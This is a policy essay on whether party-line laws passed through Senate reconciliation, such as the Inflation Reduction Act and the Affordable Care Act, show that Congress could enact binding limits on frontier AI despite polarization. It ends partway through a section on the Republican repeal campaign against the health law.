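# The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act as evidence that polarized issues can still win, and whether the same route could carry limits on frontier AI

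## The claim that polarization stalls policy, and the Senate rules it depends on

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress passed in August 2022, is the largest climate law in United States history. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, also passed without Republican votes. Many people who want legal limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, think Congress could not pass them once the subject had become one party's cause. Others cite the two laws as evidence that it could.

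### The claim and the people who hold it

Polarization here means that the two parties' positions on an issue move apart until they overlap little. Political scientists who study American climate policy generally associate it with inertia, because a bill has to get past many veto points, places where it can be stopped, including the House, the Senate and the president. The parties are close in strength, so it is unusual for one of them to control all of these at once. A policy therefore needs some support from both parties to pass and later to survive a change of government, and it lacks that support when the parties disagree completely.

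Climate is the standard example of polarization stalling policy. Thirty-odd years ago, Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned about it. By 2021, their House voting records on climate were about as far apart as the scoring allows. The best-known failure from that period is the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have set a national cap on emissions and let companies trade permits under it. The House passed it in 2009 with the help of a few Republicans, but it died in the Senate in 2010.

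Waxman–Markey is weaker evidence that polarization stalls policy than its reputation suggests. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers but were divided over the bill. More than one in six House Democrats voted against it, and Senate negotiators spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans. Over the next decade, Democrats became far more united on climate. That unity was part of the same polarization, because agreement within each party grew as the overlap between the parties shrank. Polarization therefore loses a bill votes from the other party but gains it votes from its own, and which effect matters more depends on how many votes the bill needs.

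Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, treat climate politics as a warning. They say climate campaigners had a nearly universal message, yet the issue still polarized. Carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a great deal of money making climate look like a left-wing hobby. The proposed remedies already resembled things the left wanted, such as regulation and international agreements, and campaigners confirmed the suspicion by taking up other left-wing causes. Limits on AI would also come as regulation and would fall on some of the richest companies in the world, so these writers expect AI to polarize in the same way unless somebody works to prevent it.

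Those who warn against polarization fear different outcomes. Some predict deadlock. Some worry more that opposition to AI safety will eventually become one of a party's core beliefs, and that the party will block or undo the rules whenever it governs. Others worry that policy will come too slowly. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a lifelong campaigner on emissions and economic equality, compares the contest over AI to the one over climate and describes such contests as slow going at best. "If this becomes a left v right issue we're in a lot of trouble," the author writes, adding that this is almost inevitably happening. In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that donors should spend political money partly to steer the coming fights in Congress away from partisan conflict.

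The fears of deadlock and delay need different evidence. One large party-line law, meaning one that passes with almost no minority-party votes, is enough to refute the prediction of deadlock. It does little to answer the worry about delay, since the 2022 law passed twelve years after Waxman–Markey failed.

Some political commentators make a more careful version of this claim. They argue that on issues the public watches closely, members of the minority party do not want to hand the president a success, so bills pass on a near party line or fail, but that the two parties still often legislate together on issues few people are watching. In late 2020, with little public notice, Congress put $35 billion into clean-energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a potent greenhouse gas. Hardly anybody called it a climate bill. The theory implies that a bill's supporters should keep the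 issue from looking partisan unless their own party has the votes to pass the bill alone. Most of the disagreement over the two laws is about that exception and how often it applies.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and reconstructed the debates over four AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulating private business. AI had no established place in politics then, so a bill's sponsors could attach it to whichever existing policy area was least contentious, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. They argue that this has become harder since 2022, as AI has become tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbyists have coordinated better, and legislators who agreed on soft measures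 have disagreed on stronger ones.

That last change is directly relevant to frontier AI, because a prohibition with penalties is about the strongest kind of measure there is. The study has better evidence for the early calm than for the later conflict. Its survey ended in early 2022, and about 2 per cent of the legislators approached took part. All four debates also ended in a law, so the sample may make cooperation look more common than it was.

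Health insurance in 2010 and climate in 2022 were among the most partisan subjects in Washington, and Congress passed major laws on both. People who dispute the claim that polarization stalls policy argue that a party will devote time and influence to an issue it has made its own, and accept electoral risks for it, while a cause that everybody mildly favours is easy to ignore. They attribute the years of stalemate to parties lacking the votes. Both parties have passed major laws this way. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists three recent landmark laws that passed on a party-line basis: the American Rescue Plan of 2021, the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Republicans' One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. All three are tax and spending laws.

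### What counts as winning

People on both sides of this argument talk about winning without defining it. A win can mean that Congress enacts a law, that the law contains what its advocates asked for, or that the law lasts, and a cause can easily achieve one of these without the others. In 2021 Democrats enacted a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law on their own, but it did not include the minimum wage increase that campaigners had hoped for. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act passed with concessions that environmental-justice groups had opposed, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits.

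The analysis below focuses on whether a bill passes and what it contains. Durability matters too, but a limit on AI that a later Congress repealed would at least have applied for a time, whereas a limit that sponsors removed to get the bill passed would never take effect.

### Why most bills need 60 senators

The House and the Senate both pass bills by simple majority, but getting a bill to a vote is harder in the Senate. A senator who has the floor may normally speak for as long as he or she likes, and a simple majority has no ordinary motion to end the debate and pass the bill. Senators filibuster when they use this freedom to keep a bill from reaching a vote.

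The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture, which the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes. Sixteen senators present a motion to end the debate, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. If three-fifths of all senators agree, normally 60, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. Opponents can usually make the majority go through this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. A simple majority can kill a bill by voting to "table" it, but has no corresponding power to force a vote on passing it.

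Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a senator can now filibuster simply by objecting, so 41 senators can block most bills without holding the floor. Much of the filibuster's effect is hard to see from outside, because a majority leader who expects one may never call the bill up, and sponsors may weaken a bill in advance in the hope of avoiding one.

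Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) puts the Democratic caucus at 56 seats from January 2027, after the November 2026 elections. That is a large majority by recent standards, but still four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A simple majority could abolish the 60-vote threshold by setting a new precedent, a move known as the nuclear option. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Neither party has yet done it for ordinary legislation.

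### The budget exception

Budget reconciliation is a procedure that lets tax and spending bills pass the Senate without 60 votes. Congress created it in 1974 and first used it in 1980. The process starts with a budget resolution, a plan in which the House and Senate set targets for spending and revenue. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budget Reconciliation Explainer* (2025) notes that senators cannot filibuster the resolution and the president does not sign it. Majorities in the House and Senate can therefore start the process on their own. If the resolution calls for reconciliation, it instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue, the deficit or the debt limit by specific amounts.

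The committees then write legislation to meet their figures, and Congress normally combines their work into one bill. An instruction sets an amount but largely lets the committee decide how to reach it. A committee told to reduce the deficit might raise a tax, close a loophole or cut a programme, and majorities have used that discretion to pass a good deal of policy.

The law limits how long the Senate can debate the bill on the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) treats this limit as the procedure's distinctive feature, because it removes the need for a cloture vote to end debate. The bill can then pass with a simple majority of 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president, as in 2022. *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine* (Gould, 2024) connects the appeal of this route directly to polarization. A party with a narrow majority and views far from its opponents'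 will often lack the votes to overcome a filibuster, so it tries to fit its programme into a budget bill. Majorities have tried this with immigration, labor and climate, and some attempts have failed.

The usual obstacle to passing policy through reconciliation is the Byrd rule, which sets six tests for whether a provision is properly budgetary. Any senator can object to a provision that fails one, and a successful objection removes it from the bill. Overriding an objection takes 60 votes, which a party using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster does not have.

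In practice, the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, makes this judgement. Before the text reaches the floor, she reviews it with Senate staff, a stage called the "Byrd bath", and says which provisions she thinks break the rule. Her role is advisory, as Ballotpedia's *Senate Parliamentarian* notes, and the Senate's presiding officer makes the formal ruling, but her advice carries weight. In 2021 she rejected both the minimum wage increase and a path to legal status for some unauthorized immigrants, according to the Oklahoma Policy Institute's *Budget Reconciliation*.

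Reconciliation removes one veto point, but the House must still pass the bill and the president can still veto it, so it mostly helps a party with a trifecta, meaning control of both chambers and the presidency. Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress* lists six reconciliation bills that Congress passed between 2010 and 2025. The five that became law were passed under trifectas, three Democratic and two Republican. A Republican Congress passed the sixth, and a Democratic president vetoed it. Neither party will have a trifecta when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because Democrats will control the Senate and a Republican will be president until January 2029.

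The claim that polarization stalls policy is therefore stronger for some kinds of law than for others. A united party with a trifecta and 50 senators can pass a tax and spending bill even if everyone else opposes it. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the missing votes are very hard to find if the issue has polarized. Of the two laws in the argument, the Inflation Reduction Act passed entirely through reconciliation, but only parts of the Affordable Care Act did.

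### What a binding limit on frontier AI would be

Much therefore depends on what kind of law a limit on AI is. A binding limit is a legal prohibition or duty on developing or deploying a frontier model, backed by penalties, and the company it applies to cannot opt out. Subsidies for safety research and safety conditions on federal grants do not qualify, because a company can decline the money and carry on as before.

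One way Congress could limit frontier AI is to cap the computing power used in any training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Such a law needs a specific limit and an authority able to detect violations.

Under a licensing law, by contrast, a company may not train or release a model above some threshold until an agency has approved it. The limit is the agency's power to refuse. Leicht describes current federal policy as already "a licensing regime by executive fiat", draconian at times and hands-off at others. He also points out that companies can keep their best models for internal use. A licence that covered only public release would still allow this.

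Congress could also ban a defined class of systems outright, such as any that can outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, regardless of the computing power used to build them. The hard part is writing the definition, because developers must be able to tell beforehand whether a planned model falls under it.

Caps, licences and bans are not designed to raise or spend money. A licence could carry a fee and a ban could carry a fine, but raising that money would not be the reason for passing the law.

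## Case history: how the Inflation Reduction Act passed with 50 senators

Democrats failed to pass a major climate law in 2009 with 58 members in their Senate caucus, but succeeded in 2022 with 50. They were far more united the second time, but they also proposed a very different bill and used a different procedure to pass it.

### Why cap-and-trade failed

The Waxman–Markey bill would have created a cap-and-trade system with a national emissions cap that fell over the following decades. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Its supporters counted on some Republican help in the Senate because John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, had sponsored carbon-control bills. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traces how one attempted compromise after another failed and every Republican senator eventually refused to back any version. The majority leader, Harry Reid,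 gave up in July 2010 because no version could get near 60 votes, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

Reconciliation was the only way to pass the bill without Republicans, because it required just a simple majority, but the Senate ruled it out before the House voted. On 1 April 2009 senators voted 67 to 31 to forbid the use of reconciliation for a cap-and-trade system, with 26 Democrats joining all 41 Republicans (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 126*). Only 31 of the 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted to keep the option open, 19 short of the 50 needed to pass the bill that way. Some of the 26 may have disliked the procedure more than the policy. Grist (2009) reported that the amendment's backers objected to passing major legislation outside the normal 60-vote process, while The Washington Times (2009) put more weight on lawmakers' worries about coal-producing states.

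In the same budget debate, senators voted 89 to 8 for an amendment requiring that climate legislation not raise electricity or gasoline prices. The Breakthrough Institute's *Did the Senate Just Preemptively Kill Cap and Trade?* pointed out that a cap works by making fossil energy more expensive. The 48 Democrats who voted for the amendment had therefore endorsed a condition that no effective cap could meet. The vote committed senators to little, but it suggests that very few wanted to be on record as favouring higher energy bills.

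People have offered several other explanations for the failure. Eric Pooley, a journalist who followed the campaign from the inside, told PBS (2010) that the 2008 crash made it much harder to pass anything with short-term costs. Many environmentalists blamed President Obama for putting health care first. Skocpol finds neither explanation adequate, and notes that health reformers succeeded in the same Congress and the same economy. Others point to the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, because the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat when Scott Brown, a Republican, succeeded him. The timing fits poorly, though. *Learning from past climate policy failures* charts prediction-market prices, and the odds of a climate law fell after the summer of 2009, while Brown did not win until January 2010.

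Skocpol attributes Waxman–Markey's failure to the 60-vote bar, regional divisions among Democrats, and the Republican party's long move to the right, which she weighs more heavily than most accounts do. On that reading, polarization did help defeat the bill, because Republicans withdrew their support before Democrats were united enough to pass it without them.

### What had changed by 2021

Several things helped unite Democrats over the next ten years. Unions and environmental groups fought each other less over climate, and campaigners shifted from persuading doubtful legislators to mobilizing voters who already cared. The party also lost many seats in coal and oil country and gained others in places with many university graduates. A party becomes more cohesive but smaller when its doubters lose their seats, and by 2021 the Democrats had no votes to spare.

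Their policy had changed as well. Gerry Petrella was policy director for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, for eight years. In an interview with Dumain (2023), in *Q&A*, he recalled that people in the party had been "through the wars over cap and trade" and had come to prefer tax credits and grants "rather than a punitive approach". Schumer was promoting the idea by 2018, when he wrote that any infrastructure bill should invest heavily in clean energy. Tax credits and grants were also attractive because they fit easily into a budget bill.

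Unity, policy and procedure had therefore all changed between 2009 and 2022, so comparing the two years cannot separate their effects. The history of the 2022 bill is more informative, because the same 50 senators accepted some of its climate provisions but not others.

### The budget resolution and the House bill

Democrats won the presidency and both chambers in the 2020 elections, with a Senate split 50–50 and Vice President Kamala Harris to break ties. In July 2021 their leaders agreed on a $3.5 trillion plan covering climate, health care, child care and much else. The Senate Budget Committee's *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) gives the plan's climate goals for 2030 as 80 per cent clean electricity and a 50 per cent cut in economy-wide emissions. Most of the climate items on the committee's list were subsidies, but party leaders had not given up on charging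 polluters, and the list also included a methane fee, a carbon fee on imports and a payment scheme for electricity companies.

The Senate adopted the budget resolution on 11 August by 50 votes to 49, and the House followed on 24 August. *S.Con.Res. 14* (Lynch, 2021) sets out the instructions to each committee. The Senate energy committee, for example, could add up to $198 billion to the deficit over ten years, while the Finance Committee had to reduce it by at least $1 billion. The instruction applied only to the net result, so the Finance Committee could spend any amount on tax credits if it raised at least $1 billion more elsewhere.

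The House passed its version, the Build Back Better Act, on 19 November 2021, without the electricity scheme. Akin Gump's *House Democrats Forge Ahead with $550 Billion for Climate* (2021) put the whole bill at $1.75 trillion, half the size of the summer plan.

### The Clean Electricity Performance Program

Many people thought this scheme was the most important climate measure in the package. *The Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)* (Lawson, 2021) describes the House committee's text, which would have required every electricity company in the country to raise the clean share of its supply by four percentage points a year from 2023 to 2030. The national average increase over the previous decade had been one point a year. Electricity would have counted as clean if generating a megawatt-hour released no more than 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, which would have included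 most renewables and nuclear power and excluded ordinary coal and gas plants.

A company that met its target would receive $150 for each megawatt-hour of clean power beyond the first 1.5 points of growth. A company that missed its target would pay $40 for each megawatt-hour of the shortfall and could not recover the money from its customers.

A company might sell ten million megawatt-hours a year, 25 per cent of them clean. If it reached 29 per cent, it would collect $150 on 250,000 megawatt-hours, or $37.5 million, leaving aside a stricter rule for grants in the first year. If it reached only 28 per cent, it would get nothing and owe $40 on 100,000 megawatt-hours, or $4 million. Most of the pressure came from the grant a company stood to lose. A company could also decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than building wind farms, so the programme did not guarantee any particular cut in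 emissions.

The budget rules did much to shape the programme's odd design. The more usual policy, a clean energy standard, requires companies to supply a rising share of clean power. Its costs fall on electricity customers and it has almost no effect on the federal budget, which makes it a poor candidate for reconciliation. The programme pursued a similar goal with federal money, and press reports put its cost at $150 billion over ten years. Lawson left open whether the programme would satisfy the Byrd rule.

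The grants might also have given a windfall to companies that already planned to add clean power quickly. The American Action Forum objected that a company could profit without making any long-term change by combining the large grants, the small penalties and an option to defer both for up to two years.

The programme failed because of Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, rather than the parliamentarian. Manchin would not support it, and without him the party had 49 votes. Tina Smith of Minnesota, a fellow Democrat, wrote in *U.S. Senator Tina Smith's Statement on Build Back Better Act* (2021) that Manchin had "killed off" the clean electricity plan. Petrella recalled being briefly upset, then looking for other ways to reach the same emissions target.

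### Manchin's refusals and the July deal

Manchin's vote decided whether the bill had enough support to pass. On 19 December 2021 he told Fox News that he could not vote for Build Back Better, saying, "I've tried everything humanly possible. I just can't get there," as quoted in Connecticut Public's *Joe Manchin says he won't support President Biden's Build Back Better plan* (2021). In a written statement he cited inflation, the pandemic and uncertainty abroad.

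Manchin and Schumer resumed talks in private the following spring. President Biden stayed out of them. By July, Senate aides were drafting press materials to announce a climate agreement. Then a government report showed annual inflation of 9.1 per cent, and on 14 July Manchin told Schumer that he could not support the climate spending and the tax increases. He said Democrats could either pass a small health care bill at once or wait for the next inflation figures in August and try again. Schumer started work on the health care bill, and Petrella told at least 100 Senate staff on a video conference that the climate provisions were dead.

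The Washington Post's *The two-week scramble that saved Democrats' climate agenda* (2022) reconstructs how the deal was revived, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Negotiations had been dead for four days when Manchin's staff approached Schumer's with a counterproposal on 18 July. The two senators met that afternoon in a conference room in the Capitol basement. Hardly anyone else knew. Other Democrats were still lobbying Manchin, and had persuaded the economist Larry Summers and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates to speak to him. Conservatives held a conference call to thank him for stopping the bill. On 27 July he and Schumer announced a deal, which surprised most of Washington.

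The terms were much closer to what Manchin had been asking for. New revenue and savings would total about $739 billion over ten years. Of that, according to Fortune (2022), $369 billion would go to energy and climate and $64 billion to health insurance subsidies, leaving over $300 billion to reduce the deficit. The climate spending was roughly a third less than the $555 billion or so the House had voted for. Democrats also gave up some of their proposed taxes on millionaires and on companies that use foreign tax havens.

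In return for his vote, Manchin won new oil and gas leasing in the Gulf of Mexico and off Alaska. He also won generous support for hydrogen and carbon capture, which he had long favoured, and a promise from party leaders to hold a later vote on easing permits for pipelines and other infrastructure. Schumer told reporters that he would "never" have put such provisions in the bill himself, but that Democrats needed 50 votes. The bill's new title, the Inflation Reduction Act, also addressed Manchin's main objection, at least in name.

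Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona was the last holdout. To win her vote, the sponsors dropped a plan to narrow the "carried interest" rule, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on part of their income. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on 7 August 2022, with Harris breaking the tie (Axelrod, 2022, *Senate Democrats pass climate, tax and health care bill*). The House passed it 220 to 207 on 12 August, and Biden signed it on 16 August.

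The Democrats had little time left. After the fiscal year ended in September, Republicans could have forced the bill to get 60 votes (Green 2022, *How did the Democrats' major spending bill get off life support?*). In November, the Democrats could have lost one or both chambers.

### Subsidies, charges and mandates

Nearly all the climate money went to subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) counts 20 tax credits that the law created or expanded, along with two other tax provisions for clean energy and efficiency. These voluntary incentives rewarded companies for generating clean power and making the equipment for it, and households for buying electric cars and improving their homes.

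| Provision | Kind | What happened to it by August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy tax credits and rebates | Subsidy | Passed, after cuts to the total cost |
| Clean Electricity Performance Program | Subsidy with a penalty | Manchin blocked it |
| Carbon fee on imports | Charge | Sponsors left it out |
| Methane charge | Charge | Passed almost unchanged |
| Offshore oil and gas leasing | Mandate on the government | Manchin insisted on it |

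The most prominent mandate in the energy provisions required the government to lease more seabed for drilling. None of the main climate provisions required a private company to stop emitting or close a plant.

The $369 billion was the sponsors' estimate of the cost. Most of the tax credits had no overall ceiling, so the true cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them. The sponsors also said that emissions would fall to 40 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, but emissions had already been falling for other reasons, so only part of that cut would come from the law. Schumer's staff ran their own computer models throughout the negotiations to check whether each change left the projected cut above or below 40 per cent, and Petrella remembered it moving between 38 and 42. By their own numbers, the sponsors lost the electricity programme and a third of the House's climate money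 but still ended up near their 40 per cent target, though short of the 50 per cent in the original plan.

### How the methane charge worked

The methane charge is the closest the law comes to a limit on emitters. Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the planet 28 times as much over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. It escapes from oil and gas operations through leaks, deliberate venting and incomplete burning. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026) describes the measure as the first charge, fee or tax the federal government imposed directly on greenhouse gas emissions.

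The methane charge covered nine kinds of oil and gas facility, and only those whose reported emissions exceeded the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Operators owed money only on methane above a set allowance. For a production site, the allowance was 0.2 per cent of the gas it sent to sale, and the percentages were lower for pipelines and for the plants that gather gas from wells. Jones Day's *Methane Charges* (2022) gives the rates as $900 per tonne for methane released in 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

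Suppose a gas field has an allowance of 1,000 tonnes and releases 1,500. At the opening rate of $900 a tonne, its owner would owe $450,000 for the extra 500 tonnes. But a company could offset facilities against one another, so the owner would owe nothing if it had another site 500 tonnes below its own allowance.

The law also tied the charge to methane standards that the Environmental Protection Agency was setting separately for much of the same industry. Once those standards were in force in every state, facilities that complied with them could avoid the charge. The charge was thus partly a way to encourage companies to accept rules that the agency was issuing under older legal powers. The law added $1.5 billion to help reduce methane emissions.

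These conditions made the charge very narrow. In 2024 the agency estimated from 2022 data that 2,112 relevant facilities reported their emissions. Of these, 954 were above the 25,000-tonne threshold, about 507 exceeded their allowances, and about 364 would still owe money after offsetting. The emissions subject to the charge came to 0.3 per cent of the US total, or roughly a tenth of the methane from oil and gas.

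A company could pay the charge and go on releasing as much methane as before, so the charge was a deterrent tax, meant to discourage an activity rather than raise money, and not a ban. Still, it put a cost on an industry that had fought climate policy for decades, and a senator from a state that produces coal and gas accepted it. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2022 that it was nearly identical to the version in the House bill.

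### The 2025 cuts

Republicans won control of Congress and the presidency in 2024 and used the same procedure to undo much of the law. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ended the tax credits for electric vehicles that September and the main household credits at the end of the year. According to EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025), wind and solar projects had to begin construction before 5 July 2026 or enter service before 2028 to qualify for the main electricity credits. Other low-carbon technologies kept those credits into the 2030s. Curry and Lee (2026) observe in *Congress as Problem Solver* that some credits were phased out more slowly because some Republicans were concerned about businesses that had already invested. Congress and President Trump had already cancelled the regulation needed to put the methane charge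 into effect in March 2025, and the July law moved the charge's start from 2024 to 2034 before any company had paid it.

### Because of polarization, or despite it?

The first evidence that the law passed because climate was polarized is the change in Democratic votes. In 2009, 26 Democratic senators refused to leave open the possibility of a party-line climate law, but in 2022 none voted against one. Democrats also kept trying after Manchin rejected the bill in December 2021 and again in July 2022, with an election approaching, and they accepted new oil and gas leases that many of their supporters hated. A party that regarded climate as one good cause among many would probably have settled for the health care bill. People who say polarization can help a cause have this determination in mind, and in this case they seem to be right.

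But the 26 senators in 2009 were voting on a cap that would have raised energy prices, while the 50 in 2022 were voting on a package of subsidies. Nobody knows whether the more united Democrats of 2022 could have passed a cap, because their leaders had decided years earlier not to try. Petrella, looking back, called a price on carbon "really hard to do, politically and procedurally". The party came closest to testing its new unity on something stricter with the electricity programme, which could not get a fiftieth vote. Even that is ambiguous evidence, because the programme was expensive and could be criticised for its subsidies as well as its penalties.

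Polarization also meant that Democrats had to concede more to get the fiftieth vote. Many of the subsidies would have gone to Republican areas. Just four solidly Republican states, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, had 38 per cent of the country's clean-power capacity at about that time. The same Congress passed an infrastructure law and a large semiconductor law with votes from both parties. In a less divided Senate, a few Republicans might well have supported clean-energy credits, and Schumer could then have done without Manchin. Without those Republican votes, Manchin could demand more or less what he liked, and to that extent polarization made the law smaller.

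How the law spread its costs and benefits probably mattered at least as much. The benefits went to identifiable companies, workers and car buyers. The money came from a 15 per cent minimum tax on very large corporations, stricter tax enforcement, and savings from letting Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, negotiate some drug prices. None of it was charged to electricity bills. Senators had voted 89 to 8 against higher energy prices in 2009, and the 2022 law was designed so that they would not have to vote for them. Manchin's objections in July were also about cost. He was concerned about higher taxes and the risk of adding to inflation, and he agreed once the taxes were smaller and the deficit reduction larger.

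The methane charge complicates this explanation because its costs were visible and concentrated. They would have fallen on a few hundred facilities whose owners knew exactly what they would owe. The charge may have survived because it was so narrow, or because companies could avoid it by offsetting and by complying with rules that were coming anyway, but one case is not enough to tell which.

Green's explanation focuses on how lawmakers negotiate rather than on polarization or policy design. From more than 140 congressional negotiations since 1981, he concludes that talks tend to succeed when negotiators are willing to revise the text, and that privacy, deadlines and the involvement of party leaders also help. These conditions were all present in late July 2022. But Schumer and Manchin had also negotiated privately in the months before 14 July, with the same deadlines ahead of them, and those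 talks failed. Over the next two weeks, the main changes were in the bill's content and in Manchin's confidence that it would not add to inflation.

Most plausibly, unity allowed Democrats to pass a climate law alone, and the need for Manchin's vote determined what kind of law it was. This makes the law a weaker precedent for limits on frontier AI, because a cap on training runs or a licensing requirement has much more in common with the emissions cap Democrats abandoned after 2010 than with a tax credit for solar panels. It is hard to say whether a larger majority would have gone further. With two or three more Democratic senators, Schumer would not have needed Manchin, and the electricity programme, including its penalties, might have reached the parliamentarian.

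## Case history: the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank, which regulated an industry

The Affordable Care Act is a closer precedent for limits on frontier AI than the Inflation Reduction Act, because it imposed binding duties on private companies. Democrats needed 60 Senate votes to create those duties. They used reconciliation only afterwards, mainly to adjust the related taxes, penalties and subsidies.

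### The rules for insurers and the duty to hold insurance

Before the Act, insurers in most states could refuse to cover people who bought their own insurance and were already ill, or charge them more. From 2014 they had to accept every applicant and could no longer base prices on health. With these rules alone, healthy people could have saved money by waiting until they fell ill to buy insurance, leaving insurers with the sickest customers and pushing up premiums. The Act therefore required most people to hold insurance (the individual mandate) and subsidised premiums for low- and middle-income households.

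Most people who ignored the mandate owed a penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Health Insurance Provisions in the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* gives the full penalty from 2016 as the greater of $695 per adult or 2.5 per cent of household income above the personal tax exemption. A single person with $40,000 above the exemption would have owed $1,000. The tax authority could deduct the penalty from a refund, but it could not prosecute anyone or seize property for not paying. The Congressional Budget Office expected individuals to pay $17 billion in penalties by 2019, so it evidently assumed that many people would rather pay than comply.

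The premium and cost-sharing subsidies would cost $464 billion over ten years, and Congress could have passed them through reconciliation. The rules for insurers fit that process much less well, because they governed private contracts and affected the federal budget only indirectly.

### Sixty votes in December 2009

Democrats first looked for Republican support. Three senators from each party met 31 times between June and September 2009 without agreeing on a bill. One of the Republicans, Olympia Snowe of Maine, backed a committee's version in October, but no Republican voted for the bill on the Senate floor. Harry Reid, the majority leader, therefore needed all 58 Democrats and the two independents who caucused with them. Each of the 60 was a pivotal senator, one whose vote decides whether a bill gets the votes it needs.

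Joe Lieberman, an independent from Connecticut, and Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, took full advantage of this. Reid dropped the "public option", a government insurance plan that would have competed with private ones, because both men opposed it. Lieberman also stopped a plan to let people aged 55 to 64 buy into Medicare. Nelson won limits on abortion coverage and extra federal health money for Nebraska. But the duties on insurers and the individual mandate survived the bargaining.

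The insurers' attitude may have helped. In March 2009 they offered to stop charging sick people more if the law required everybody to hold insurance, which would bring them millions of new customers. Drug companies promised $80 billion towards cheaper medicines and a lower cost for the reform, in return for an assurance that the government would not negotiate their prices. It is hard to think of anything similar that a cap on training runs would offer AI developers. A licensing law might appeal to the largest of them if smaller rivals found it harder to comply, but that is a much weaker incentive than a law requiring people to buy their product.

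The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 39 on Christmas Eve. *Senate approves sweeping health reform bill, 60-39* (Glendinning, 2009) describes the vote as strictly party-line and notes that it followed a series of procedural motions that each needed 60 votes.

### Two bills in March 2010

Scott Brown's victory in Massachusetts on 19 January 2010 left Democrats with 59 Senate seats. The House and Senate had each passed a health bill, and party leaders had been working on a compromise between them. Any compromise would have needed 60 votes in the Senate again. The House could avoid another Senate vote only by passing the Senate's Christmas Eve bill unchanged, which House Democrats were unwilling to do.

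Party leaders got round this with a second bill. The House would pass the Senate's text unchanged, and both chambers would then amend it through reconciliation. According to PBS's *House passes historic health reform legislation*, the House approved the Senate's text by 219 to 212, with 34 Democrats opposed, and the package of amendments by 220 to 211. Both votes took place on 21 March, and President Obama signed the Senate's bill two days later.

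The Senate passed the second bill on 25 March by 56 to 43. KFF Health News' *House Passes Final Piece Of Landmark Health Reform, 220-207* lists Nelson among the three Democrats who voted against it. He could have stopped the whole reform in December, but by March the leaders no longer needed his vote. Insurance Journal's *Congress Approves Final Healthcare Bill Changes* (2010) reported that the parliamentarian found two minor provisions on student loans had no budgetary effect. Removing them changed the text, so the House had to vote again. It passed the final version by 220 to 207.

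The Congressional Research Service's *Private Health Insurance* (2010) compares the two bills. The first created nearly all the duties, and the second mostly changed dollar amounts.

| Provision | Senate bill, passed with 60 votes | Reconciliation bill, passed with 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on excluding existing illnesses | Created it | Extended it to older employer plans |
| Limits on pricing by health | Created them | No change |
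| Individual mandate | Created it | Changed an exemption |
| Penalty for individuals from 2016 | $750 or 2 per cent of income | $695 or 2.5 per cent of income above the exemption |
| Penalty for larger employers offering no cover | $750 per full-time worker | $2,000 per full-time worker, not counting the first 30 |
| Premium subsidies | Created them | Raised them for many households |

The division was not complete, because the second law also imposed duties on private companies, and it passed with 56 votes. The first law had exempted existing insurance plans from many of its new rules, and the second removed some of those exemptions. Older plans now also had to cover customers' children up to the age of 26 and could no longer put a lifetime limit on benefits. Gould finds that the parliamentarian is more lenient towards provisions that modify an existing programme than towards those that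 create one. That may have helped here, because the original rules had become law two days before the Senate voted. But the second law's duties only extended existing rules, which 60 senators had already approved, to more plans.

### The repeal campaign and the $0 penalty

Republicans promised to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and from January 2015 they controlled both chambers. That autumn the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have abolished the individual and employer mandates. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule. Repealing both mandates would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but she considered even that small compared with the effect on the 270 million people subject to the individual mandate.

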